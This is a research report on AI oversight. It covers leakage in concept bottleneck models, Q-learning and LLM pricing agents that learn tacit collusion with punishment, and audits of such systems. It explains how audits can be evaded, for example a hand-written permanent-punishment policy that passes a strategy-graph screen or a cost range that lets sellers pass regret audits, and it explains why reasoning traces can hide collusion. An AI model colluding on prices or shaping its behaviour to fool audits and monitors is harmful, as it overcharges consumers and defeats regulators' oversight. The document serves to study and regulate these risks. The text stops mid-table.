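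Almudévar and colleagues propose adding the missing penalty. Their method pushes the number behind a concept towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 during training. On the log-odds scale, the difference between 0.62 and 0.60 is 0.08. With that much noise, a rule for telling the two groups apart would be right about 52% of the time. The network could make the groups easier to distinguish by moving the number to 4 for melanomas and 2 for harmless moles, but this adds 0.5 to the penalty for each photograph, thousands of times the earlier 0.0001. A developer can choose how heavily to weight the penalty. If it is heavy enough to remove all the leakage, the limits in the table apply. A lighter penalty restores some of the accuracy along with some of the leakage.

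Other designs give the rule information beyond the named concepts, such as unnamed numbers taken from the image. This can make the network as accurate as an unrestricted one, but largely by undoing the restriction. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that concept embedding models, which have this extra capacity built in, classified birds about equally well after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. If removing most of the concepts doesn't affect the decisions, reading the list of concepts explains little about them.

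### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because experts can rarely name in advance everything that matters for a decision and labelling every concept in every training image is expensive. For the 100 moles, a clinic that forbids leakage gets half the diagnoses wrong because nobody thought to list the haze. Espinosa Zarlenga says that if accuracy matters, information has to bypass the concepts, and designers should control how it does so.

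The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The additional part of the representation must contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that a correction changes. The clinic's leakage fails the second condition because the same number encodes both the streaks and the haze, so correcting the streaks erases the information about the haze. If the haze had its own number, the doctor could set streaks to 1.00 without changing it.

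To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the label loss after every concept is set to its true value. In the clinic's model, with every score at 39, this loss averages about 19.5, compared with 0.31 before the correction, so training would strongly push the network to move its message elsewhere. The term doesn't guarantee that the second condition holds, but Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that it usually will, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution and using a concept where it already is is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

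The main experiment used photographs of birds with 22 named concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with very little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, and the first improved when people corrected its concepts. This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The same model without the new term did not benefit from corrections, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can cause this.

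The missing concepts probably account for less than the full 26-point gap. Parisini and colleagues also kept 22 bird concepts and reached 84% using the concepts' true values. Their classifier was more flexible, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that many of the stricter model's errors came from misjudged concepts rather than missing ones. Better concept detectors might close part of the gap without any leakage.

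For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compares the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky and strict models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the new term, the overlap was only 2.0. This is good evidence that the leaky model gives the named concepts a similar role, but the 500 unnamed numbers could still matter a lot, because many small weights can add up. If every input is between 0 and 1, five weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a score, while 500 weights of 0.1 can add 50.

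The paper's reply to the worry about readability is less convincing. Espinosa Zarlenga says that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But a strict model's decision follows entirely from its concepts and its rule, so a reader can reconstruct it even when it is wrong. The concepts fail to explain the bird's true species, and with a leaky model the reader can't fully reconstruct the decision either.

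The kind of information that leaks also matters. Suppose the clinic's doctors place a ruler next to moles that already worry them. A side channel can pick up the ruler as easily as the haze. Both will improve accuracy on the clinic's own photographs, but only the haze will help with photographs that patients take at home. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the risk of such shortcuts seriously but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Shortcuts do arise in neural networks generally, but keeping them out is one of the main reasons for building a bottleneck.

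Leakage is therefore most useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, mistakes are easy to detect, and correcting the system matters more than knowing all its reasons. This is true of sorting photographs of birds, but not of treating cancer. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

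Parisini and colleagues recommend a check before training the full system. The developer fits increasingly flexible rules to the true concepts, and if none is accurate enough, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. She can then add concepts, which for the clinic would mean labelling the haze in every training photograph. If she has no more labels, they advise her to conclude that the data don't suit a concept-based model.

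## Pricing tables that learn to keep prices high

A concept bottleneck's hidden behaviour comes from the network that feeds its readable rule. Two pricing tables that use no network and take only last night's prices as inputs can still keep prices high together, and reading either table alone would not reveal this.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

Suppose two invented hotels stand on the same street and each extra guest costs them nothing. On any night, each hotel lets

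rooms = 120 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

If the rival charges r, a hotel earns most by charging (120 + r)/4. When both charge €40, neither gains by changing its own price in a single round, so €40 is the competitive price. A manager who ran both hotels would charge the monopoly price of €60.

| Hotel's price | Rival's price | Hotel earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €40 | €3,200 | €3,200 |
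| €60 | €60 | €3,600 | €3,600 |
| €45 | €60 | €4,050 | €2,700 |

The last row shows why €60 is hard to maintain. A hotel that cuts its price to €45 earns €450 more that night. But if both hotels then charge €40 for two nights, it earns €400 less each night, so the cut loses money overall. Hotels that expect this may stay at €60 without speaking to each other, which is tacit collusion. An ordinary cartel needs an agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) mentions British poster sellers who agreed to coordinate their prices on Amazon and used simple pricing software to do it.

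### Filling in a table by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could reach high prices with no agreement and no instruction to collude. They used Q-learning, which fills in a table. Each row stands for a pair of prices from the last round, and each column for a price the seller could charge now. The entry estimates the seller's total profit from now on, with each later round counting 5% less than the one before. After every round, the algorithm updates one entry:

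new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ is the weight on the future (0.95). Suppose both hotels charged €60 last night, and one hotel's entry for €45 in that row is €71,000. That hotel tries €45 and earns €4,050. The next row is for the prices €45 and €60, and its best entry is only €69,000, because the rival usually cuts its price after such a night. The new entry is 0.85 × 71,000 + 0.15 × (4,050 + 0.95 × 69,000) = €70,790, which is €210 lower than before, although the hotel earned more than usual.

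Calvano and colleagues gave each of two sellers 15 possible prices, so each seller's table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and gradually switched to the price with the highest entry in the row. A run ended once those best prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which left a fixed price list with 225 rows and one price in each.

The researchers measured success by the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the sellers gained:

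profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the main experiment, which would be €3,540 a night for each hotel. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future profits hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%. Sellers with no memory of past prices also gained little. Some of these small gains may come only from the spacing of the 15 prices.

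To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both sellers follow their pricing tables again. In the next round the other seller cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, however large the first cut had been. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the seller that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits. After a small cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to the old price.

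### Reading one list and running two

A list for the hotels with only three prices shows why this is hard to spot. Both hotels use it:

| Last night's prices | Tonight's price |
|---|---|
| Both €60 | €60 |
| Both €50 | €60 |
| Both €40 | €50 |
| The two prices differed | €40 |

The last line helps make price cuts unprofitable, though it looks harmless because €40 is what a competitive hotel would charge if its rival had just cut its price to €40. Suppose both hotels charge €60 and one cuts its price to €40. Both charge €40 the next night, €50 the night after, and then €60 again. Over the three nights before prices return to €60, the hotel that made the cut earns 4,000 + 3,200 + 3,500 = €10,700, compared with €10,800 if it had kept its price at €60.

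Whether the table keeps prices high depends on the rival. Against one that always charges €40, it alternates between €40 and €50. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain initially dropped from 85% to about 20%, before the algorithms had adapted to each other. The tables also varied so much between runs that their average looked almost flat and fairly competitive. An overseer can read every entry of a frozen table and still miss the punishment, because it appears only when she follows both sellers' tables together.

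### Long training and sensitivity to design

With moderate settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at five minutes a round. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train their software in simulations before using it. A simulated rival may behave differently from the real one, but the re-paired sellers settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower profit gain. Neural networks can learn faster because each update applies to many situations. In the same market, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports an average price of 1.65 for neural sellers, about 38% of the way from the competitive price (1.47) to the monopoly price (1.93).

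The size of the effect depends on the market. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers, 56% with four, and below 60% when one seller entered and left at random. The effect may depend even more on whether the sellers use the same kind of algorithm. In experiments with ten sellers, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found prices above the competitive level only when most of the sellers used an algorithm called UCB-T. This could happen if sellers all buy the same software.

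Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms had learned badly, which would let a better one undercut them and drive prices down. They worked out the best possible reply to each frozen list. In about half the runs of the main experiment, both sellers were already playing it, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their profit. This answers the concern about bad learning for their market, but not for one in which costs and demand keep changing.

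### High prices without threats

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that sellers can keep prices high without collusion, a word economists have usually reserved for high prices backed by punishment. They collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. The fastest retailer reacted to price changes by the two weekly ones, which charged about 28% and 33% more than it did for identical products.

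Suppose one hotel sets its price for the week, while the other can respond at once with its own best price. The slow hotel knows that if it charges €4 more, its rival will charge €1 more, so it chooses €42.86 and the fast hotel charges €40.71. They earn €3,214 and €3,315 a night respectively, both more than the competitive €3,200. The fast hotel undercuts its rival and earns more, as fast retailers do in the model, and it does so without making threats.

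Prices can rise further if both hotels commit to a formula. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown give the example of sellers who each cut their price by one cent for every three cents that a rival cuts. For the hotels, this could be

price = €30 + (rival's price) / 3

Both hotels end up charging €45. Neither can earn more by changing its price, because a hotel that charges p while its rival follows the formula earns p × (150 − 5p/3), which is highest at p = 45. If each hotel instead matches nine-tenths of any change in the other's price, a suitable formula leads both to charge about €57.

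The competitive reply, (120 + r)/4, equals €30 + r/4, so it differs from the other formula only in adding a quarter of r instead of a third. An inspector who doesn't know the demand for rooms can't tell which formula is competitive. Brown and MacKay find that linear formulas can support prices as high as full collusion would. They also cite a study of German petrol stations in which prices in two-station markets rose only where both stations adopted pricing software. Either punishment or mutual commitment could explain this.

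*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) goes further: one seller ignores its rival entirely. The other seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as any single price would have earned against the same rival prices.

Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper of two shops and will pay up to €100. Shop B tosses a coin each morning and charges €100 or €45. Shop A learns from experience. If A charges €99, it sells on half the days and averages €49.50 a day, which is more than the €44 it would earn by charging €44 and selling every day. A therefore learns to charge €99. B sells on the days when it charges €45 and averages €22.50. The customer pays €72 on average, even though B's prices can't respond to anything A does. If B charged €45 every day, A would learn to charge €44 and B would earn nothing.

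The paper proves that both sellers get at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue in such cases. The proven fractions are small, but numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly price. The model is narrow, with two sellers and a fixed number of sales, but the result still undermines any rule that looks only for threats.

### Auditing the graph of price moves

A price list may look harmless on its own, so an auditor could examine the moves that two lists produce together. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose recording how both frozen policies respond to every possible pair of last-round prices. The auditor draws each pair as a point, with an arrow to the pair that follows it. She doesn't need to know demand, costs or even which prices are high.

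The three-price list above has nine price pairs. The six with unequal prices all lead to (€40, €40), then to (€50, €50) and then to (€60, €60), where prices stay. If both hotels always charged €40, every pair would lead straight to (€40, €40). The last column gives each measure's correlation with the profit gain across 1,800 pairs of policies learned by Q-learning.

| Measure | Always €40 | Three-price list | Correlation |
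|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that lead directly to the final pair, including itself | 9 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Most pairs whose route includes any one pair other than the final one | 1 | 8 | +0.67 |
| Average number of steps to the final pair | 0.89 | 2.33 | +0.57 |

The signs are consistent with the idea that punishment forces prices to follow an indirect path. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation in profit gain, which is enough to help decide whom to investigate but not to convict anyone. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cut-off and call the method a screen. A bottleneck in the graph can also come from an arbitrary response to prices that rarely occurred in training.

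The method misses policies that punish a deviation permanently. Suppose two hotels charge €60 until one deviates, and €40 from then on. In the graph, no arrow leads to (€60, €60) from any other pair. The other eight pairs form a larger, separate part, and the method examines only that part, which looks competitive. Q-learning rarely produces such policies, because a single random price would end the high prices, but a programmer who wanted to pass the audit could write one.

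The audit also needs policies that are frozen and contain no randomness. The graph grows quickly with memory. For two sellers with 15 prices each, it has 225 points if they remember one round and 50,625 if they remember two. The auditor must also make sure that the policies she examines are the ones the sellers use.

### Auditing prices for regret

An alternative is to examine a seller's past prices and sales. Jason Hartline and two co-authors proposed this in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extended it. The test uses calibrated regret, the amount a seller could have gained by consistently replacing each price it charged with another:

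calibrated regret = (1/T) × the maximum over σ of Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price in round t, and u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round if the rival's price had stayed the same. The rule σ assigns a replacement to every price, such as "whenever you charged €60, charge €45". Each hotel has a regret of €450 a night if both charge €60 every night, and zero if both charge €40.

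A weaker test compares the seller's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned over all rounds. Suppose half the nights are busy, and on those nights the 120 in the demand formula becomes 240. The competitive prices are then €40 on quiet nights and €80 on busy ones, but both hotels charge €50 and €100. Each earns €8,750 a night on average. Charging the best single price, €63.75, would have earned each hotel about €8,128, so both pass the weaker test. Calibrated regret allows a separate replacement for each price. Replacing €50 with €42.50 gains €112.50 on quiet nights, and replacing €100 with €85 gains €450 on busy ones, so the regret is about €281 a night. Hartline and colleagues show that sellers can evade the weaker test even without this kind of private information about demand.

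The auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 method therefore required sellers to charge every possible price with some probability. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about prices without evidence, so a seller passes only if its regret would be low under that assumption.

The seller's costs are harder to deal with. Suppose both hotels charge €60 and the regulator doesn't know that their true cost per room is zero.

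| Assumed cost per room | Best price against €60 | Regret per night |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €45 | €450 |
| €10 | €50 | €200 |
| €20 | €55 | €50 |
| €30 | €60 | €0 |

A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in the range the regulator considers possible. If that range goes up to €30, the hotels pass while charging the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, which failed the audit when the range was narrow and accurate but had low regret when the range extended far above their true costs. They conclude that the regulator may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry.

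This audit can catch high prices held up by permanent punishment without access to anyone's software, but it has to cover every seller. In the coin-toss example, A has no regret, while B has a regret of €75.50 because it could have charged €98 every day. The audit may also miss moderate overcharging. The hotels that follow a third of each other's price changes charge €45 instead of €40, but their regret is only about €28 a night, less than 1% of what they earn. With noisy sales data, an auditor could easily mistake a regret that small for chance.

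### What a seller loses if it may not react

A ban on using rivals' prices would be easier to enforce than either audit, because an inspector would only have to check a rule's inputs. The small gains of Calvano's memoryless sellers suggest that it could work. (What courts and legislators have actually restricted is a separate matter.)

The seller would lose some useful information. Suppose a hotel charges €40 and its rival raises its price to €60 because of higher costs. The hotel's best response is €45, so it loses €50 a night, or 1.2%, by staying at €40. If the rival instead drops its price to €20, staying at €40 also loses the hotel €50 a night, or 2%.

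Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five retailers and simulated what would happen if they all set prices at the same time and could not react to each other. Compared with this simulation, the existing system raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and lowered consumers' gains from trade by 4.1%. Switching to simultaneous pricing would therefore cost the retailers about 9% of their profits, from around 4% for the two slowest to change prices to 18% for the fastest. These estimates are rough because Brown and MacKay assumed equal costs and inferred market shares largely from Google searches.

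This 9% is a loss of capability if capability is measured by profit, but most of it is money that the retailers would otherwise take from their customers. In the model, the total welfare of firms and consumers falls by only 0.3% when retailers can react.

Banning only some sellers from reacting to rivals' prices could backfire. If one hotel may not react and the other may, they are like the slow and fast hotels, and both charge more than €40. A hotel banned from reading rivals' prices can also still react to them indirectly if it learns from its own sales, because it will notice when a rival's price cut takes away its guests. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a stricter rule that would forbid this too, but find it far too limiting because algorithms could no longer respond to market conditions.

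Sellers can end up charging high prices even when their demand estimates ignore rivals. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that repeatedly estimate demand from their own prices and sales, then charge the price that would be most profitable if the estimate were right. If the hotels' prices happen to rise and fall together, each hotel sees its sales fall by one room for every extra euro, instead of the two it would lose by raising its price alone. It therefore estimates demand as 120 − p and charges €60, the monopoly price.

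Baek and colleagues prove that prices can reach the monopoly level when firms begin by trying the same range of prices, and also find prices above the competitive level in simulations based on a real rental market. Rivals' prices are not among the inputs an inspector would see.

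## Language models that set prices and write out their reasons

A pricing table lists prices without reasons, so an overseer has to work out why two hotels stay at €60. A language model can write down its reasons before it sets a price, and she can read them every night. It also needs much less training than Calvano's algorithms, which took about 850,000 rounds to settle. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, report that two language models settled on high prices after an average of 195 rounds. The last 100 rounds only confirmed that the two prices stayed within 5% of each other.

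### One round with a pricing agent

Suppose a hotel uses such an agent to set its room prices. Every evening, a program sends the model a prompt containing an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the cost of a room, the highest price allowed, and recent prices, sales and profits. The model has no memory between evenings, so the prompt also includes the plan it wrote the night before. The model then writes a reasoning trace, a new plan and a price.

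*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of such a plan: hold the price at 2.10, and if a rival drops below 2.00, match the rival's price within one round. Anyone can see the threat in this plan, unlike the one in the hotels' three-price list.

The model doesn't have to follow its plan and can rewrite it the next evening, so the plan isn't a fixed decision procedure, though it looks like one. A neural network still turns the prompt into a trace and a price, and because its output is partly random, the same prompt can produce a different trace and price. An overseer who has read 300 traces knows the stated reasons for 300 prices, but not what the agent would charge if its rival closed for a week.

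The trace may also leave things out. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites an earlier finding that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A readable trace therefore doesn't make the model's procedure inspectable, though it may still be useful evidence about that procedure.

### Two endings for the same prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. The agents didn't know the demand formula and could communicate only through their prices. Each of the two prompts had 21 runs of 300 rounds.

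Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One, which this report calls the profit-protecting prompt, also told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the price-cutting prompt, instead allowed risky or aggressive options for gathering data and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

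According to Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the profit-protecting prompt led to much higher prices, some above the monopoly price. Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in a market where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93. In seven baseline runs per prompt, the average price was $1.73 with the profit-protecting prompt and $1.40 with the price-cutting one, so only the profit-protecting prompt kept the average above the competitive level. Changing the end of the prompt moved the average price by about three-quarters of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

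An overseer could read and understand both prompts in a minute and find nothing to object to, but their effect on prices is still hidden behaviour.

Fish and colleagues found that agents with the profit-protecting prompt already had the information that lower prices increase sales, so the other prompt didn't simply supply a missing fact. These agents wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such writing affected prices, the researchers returned finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set significantly higher prices. This is good evidence that the notes affect prices, but it doesn't show that they contain all the reasons for them.

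The evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. In Garra's summary of the GPT-4 results, an agent with the profit-protecting prompt charged about 1 cent less after its rival's price had been 10 cents lower. An agent with the price-cutting prompt charged about a fifth of a cent less.

### Comparing stated causes with actual ones

Lee and Park tested whether the reasons an agent gives for its prices are the ones that drive them. They ran nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of them in markets with three. All the sellers in a market used the same model.

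They drew two causal graphs for two sellers. If a hotel's agent writes that it will lose guests because its rival has cut prices, the stated graph gets an arrow from "rival's price" to "own demand". A separate language model reads every trace and lists such claims, and the graph keeps those that appear in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.

The second graph comes from the numbers alone. A Granger causality test predicts the hotel's price from its own past prices, then adds the rival's past prices. If the prediction improves by more than chance would explain, the graph gets an arrow from "rival's price" to "own price". A second method checks for links that the first may miss, and the graph keeps any arrow that either method finds. Lee and Park then compare the two graphs' links and the directions of their arrows, using only four variables that every model mentioned: own price, rival's price, own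 demand and own profit.

They used a simpler method for three sellers. A stated link means one seller's traces mention another seller's price or strategy, and an actual link means one seller's past prices help predict another's. The table shows six of the eight models. Profit gain is Calvano's measure, from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

| Model used by all three sellers | Profit gain | Match between stated and actual links |
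|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.359 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5 | 0.271 | 0.594 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.341 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.304 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.548 | 0.443 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.573 | 0.325 |

GPT-5 had the closest match and still priced above the competitive level. Its average profit gain was roughly what three sellers would get by all charging 1.49 instead of the competitive 1.37, but this average is uncertain because it comes from only six runs. Across all 48 runs, the correlation between match and profit gain was 0.25, which could be due to chance. If dishonest reasons went together with high prices, the correlation should have been clearly negative.

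(The two-seller profit figures are less reliable. Lee and Park take the competitive profit to be 0.183, but their demand formula gives 0.223, so competitive sellers would score about 0.30 instead of 0.)

However, the match is a weak test of honesty. The prompt tells each agent its rivals' prices and asks it to consider their behaviour, so an agent will almost automatically mention them in 5 of 300 rounds. The variation is mostly in whether the sellers' prices move together. In one typical run, the Claude Sonnet agents reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. When collusion keeps prices stable, past prices have no changes to predict, so the test will find few links, even if each seller keeps its price high only because the others do. An agent that truthfully gives this reason can therefore appear to be giving a false one.

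The scores also don't follow the paper's definition. In one GPT-5 run, all six possible links appear in both networks, which should give a match of 1, but the paper reports 0.682. The link counts still support GPT-5's first place, since both of its networks were complete in five of six runs.

In the two-seller markets, Lee and Park also compared the agents' stated intentions with their actions. They classed each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording, and each price by whether it was below, above or close to the rival's last price. On a scale where 0 means no difference between the two, Claude Haiku scored 0.03, Claude Sonnet 0.10 and GPT-5 0.23. Claude Sonnet, which made the highest profits, therefore cooperated fairly openly. This measure is crude too, because it counts two sellers who both charge the monopoly price as neutral.

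Even if all these reasons were honest, the agents could still be colluding. Suppose a hotel's agent writes, "Our rival is still at €60. If we cut our price, it will cut too, so we should stay at €60." Every word may be true, and this may be the agent's actual reason for charging €60. An overseer who checks only whether the reasons are genuine would approve it, although it openly describes tacit collusion. To object, she needs a standard for which prices or reasons are acceptable.

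Lee and Park's results support their conclusion that reading traces cannot be the only safeguard. In their subtitle, they make the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. But they never asked anyone to pick out the colluding agents from their traces, and they say a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone.

Overseers may not always have written reasoning this clear. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

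### Patience, information and different rivals

The experiments above used identical agents, but real competitors differ. Keppo and colleagues start with a simple model of two sellers in which one cut to the competitive price keeps both there for ever. A seller will keep its price high if it values each round's profit at no less than this fraction of the previous round's:

(D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

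D is the profit from cutting the price while the rival keeps its price high, C is the profit when both keep their prices high, and N is the profit when both charge the competitive price. The chance that the rival notices the cut is ρ. For the two hotels, D = €4,000, C = €3,600 and N = €3,200. If the rival always notices, the fraction is 400/800 = 0.5. If it notices only a quarter of the time, the fraction rises to 400/500 = 0.8, so only more patient hotels would stay at €60.

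The researchers then tested this with DeepSeek-R1 agents, using ten runs per condition. They set an agent's patience by writing either 0.95 or 0 in its prompt, and limited its information by leaving out the rival's past prices. The last column compares each price with the competitive price for that number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
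| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One agent and a frozen Q-learning table | $1.51 | 2% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 15% |

One number in the prompt therefore lowered the price of a matching pair from 22% above the competitive level to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues do not report profits, but their demand formula implies that each seller's profit fell by about a third.

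They conclude that more sellers break up collusion, which is only partly true. They compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and so report a markup of just 3% for five sellers. With five sellers, the competitive price is about $1.31. The five agents failed to settle on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but even the lowest price in the last round was on average 15% above $1.31. When there were only three agents, they charged exactly the monopoly price for three sellers.

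Differences between agents do not always help customers either. Lee placed four sellers in a market, each using the cheapest model from one of four companies, and ran each combination of models 20 times. When all four used the same model, Claude sellers gained 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers gained none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although markets with one seller of each kind were. Gemini sellers tended to raise prices across the market, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that slightly undercut them. A regulator who encouraged firms to use different models might therefore achieve little, depending on which models the firms chose.

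### Telling the agent not to collude

An instruction restricts an agent in ordinary language, without fixing the steps by which it decides. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion but not how to do so, and ran each condition five times:

| GPT-5-mini sellers | Price without instruction | Price with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $2.31 | $1.04 |
| One patient, one impatient | $2.00 | $1.05 |
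| One can't see the other's past prices | $2.09 | $1.44 |
| Two impatient agents | $1.05 | $1.03 |

Each unit costs the seller $1.00, so the two patient agents went from charging more than a monopolist would to charging barely above cost. Under the demand formula, with 100 potential customers a round, each seller earns about $23.90 at the higher price and $2.20 at the lower one, a loss of 91%. Most of this loss is unnecessary, because each would earn $22.30 at the competitive price, only about 7% less than at the higher price.

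An overseer could not have predicted a price of $1.04 from reading the instruction. The instruction stopped the agents from overcharging but gave them no procedure for finding the competitive price. Sellers who care only about tonight's profit should charge $1.47, but the impatient agents had trouble finding this price even without the instruction.

The result may not apply to other models or markets. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. A prompt that banned collusion didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

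### Simulated damages

Garra compared a warning in the prompt with a penalty that reduces the agent's profit. The warning was that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might intervene or impose penalties. The penalty draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel finally settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do.

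Each seller accumulates damages X, and the regulator deducts a share φ of them every round:

X = 0.9 × (X in the last round) + 0.15 × (price − 1.47) × quantity sold

φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × (z − 0.2)

Here z measures prices over the last 25 rounds on a scale from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1). If z is below 0.2, φ stays at 0.02, and it rises a little further when prices are going up. Prices at or below $1.47 add no damages. The agents see only the profit that remains and know nothing about the formula.

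If both sellers keep the same price for a long time, each earns these amounts per round:

| Price | Profit before penalty | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $22.29 | $0.00 | $22.29 |
| $1.65 | $28.93 | $2.05 | $26.88 |
| $1.93 | $33.75 | $16.33 | $17.42 |

The penalty makes monopoly pricing a bad idea but leaves moderate overcharging profitable. Even so, the agents with the profit-protecting prompt ended up charging well below $1.65. The table below shows the average prices over the last 50 rounds of seven runs. Garra plots the profits but doesn't list them, so the last column is a rough estimate that assumes both sellers charged the average price in the profit-protecting column.

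| Intervention | Price, profit-protecting prompt | Price, price-cutting prompt | Estimated profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $31.20 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $26.60 |
| Damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $22.60 after penalty |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | $1.29 | $12.40 |

On these estimates, the warning costs each seller about 15% of its profit and the damages about 28%. Most of the 28% loss comes from lower prices. Garra measured the penalty itself at 4.7% of profit with the profit-protecting prompt and 1.6% with the price-cutting one. If prices had stayed at $1.51 in every run, the penalty would have been about 0.2%, so prices in some runs were probably still well above the competitive level.

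The third seller charged random prices between $1.43 and $1.52. It cut the agents' estimated profit by 60%, but largely by taking their customers. If the two agents had charged the competitive price for this new market, they would still have earned only about $13.90 each.

Seven runs are too few to rank the interventions with confidence. With damages, the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant, but it was still 8 cents. Prices under the price-cutting prompt were also slightly higher with the warning and with the damages, which may be chance. Garra chose the penalty's settings to suit this experiment and tested only one model, so a model better at coordinating might have found the profitable prices around $1.65.

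The agents' plans poorly explain why prices fell. Garra searched them for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that any agent had noticed the deductions. The matches were about customers lost to a cheaper rival, or came from words like "refine". With the profit-protecting prompt, one group of plans described stable coordination at around $1.47. An overseer looking for cooperative language would have flagged these agents, although $1.47 is the competitive price.

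## Language models that write or feed a fixed program

A pricing agent can drop its plan the next evening, because the plan is only text that the model reads. Developers can make the plan binding by turning it into a program, which the language model either writes or supplies with facts. The table compares these two designs with an agent that follows written instructions.

| Design | Before the first case | On each case |
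|---|---|---|
| Write once | instructions → model → program | case → program → decision |
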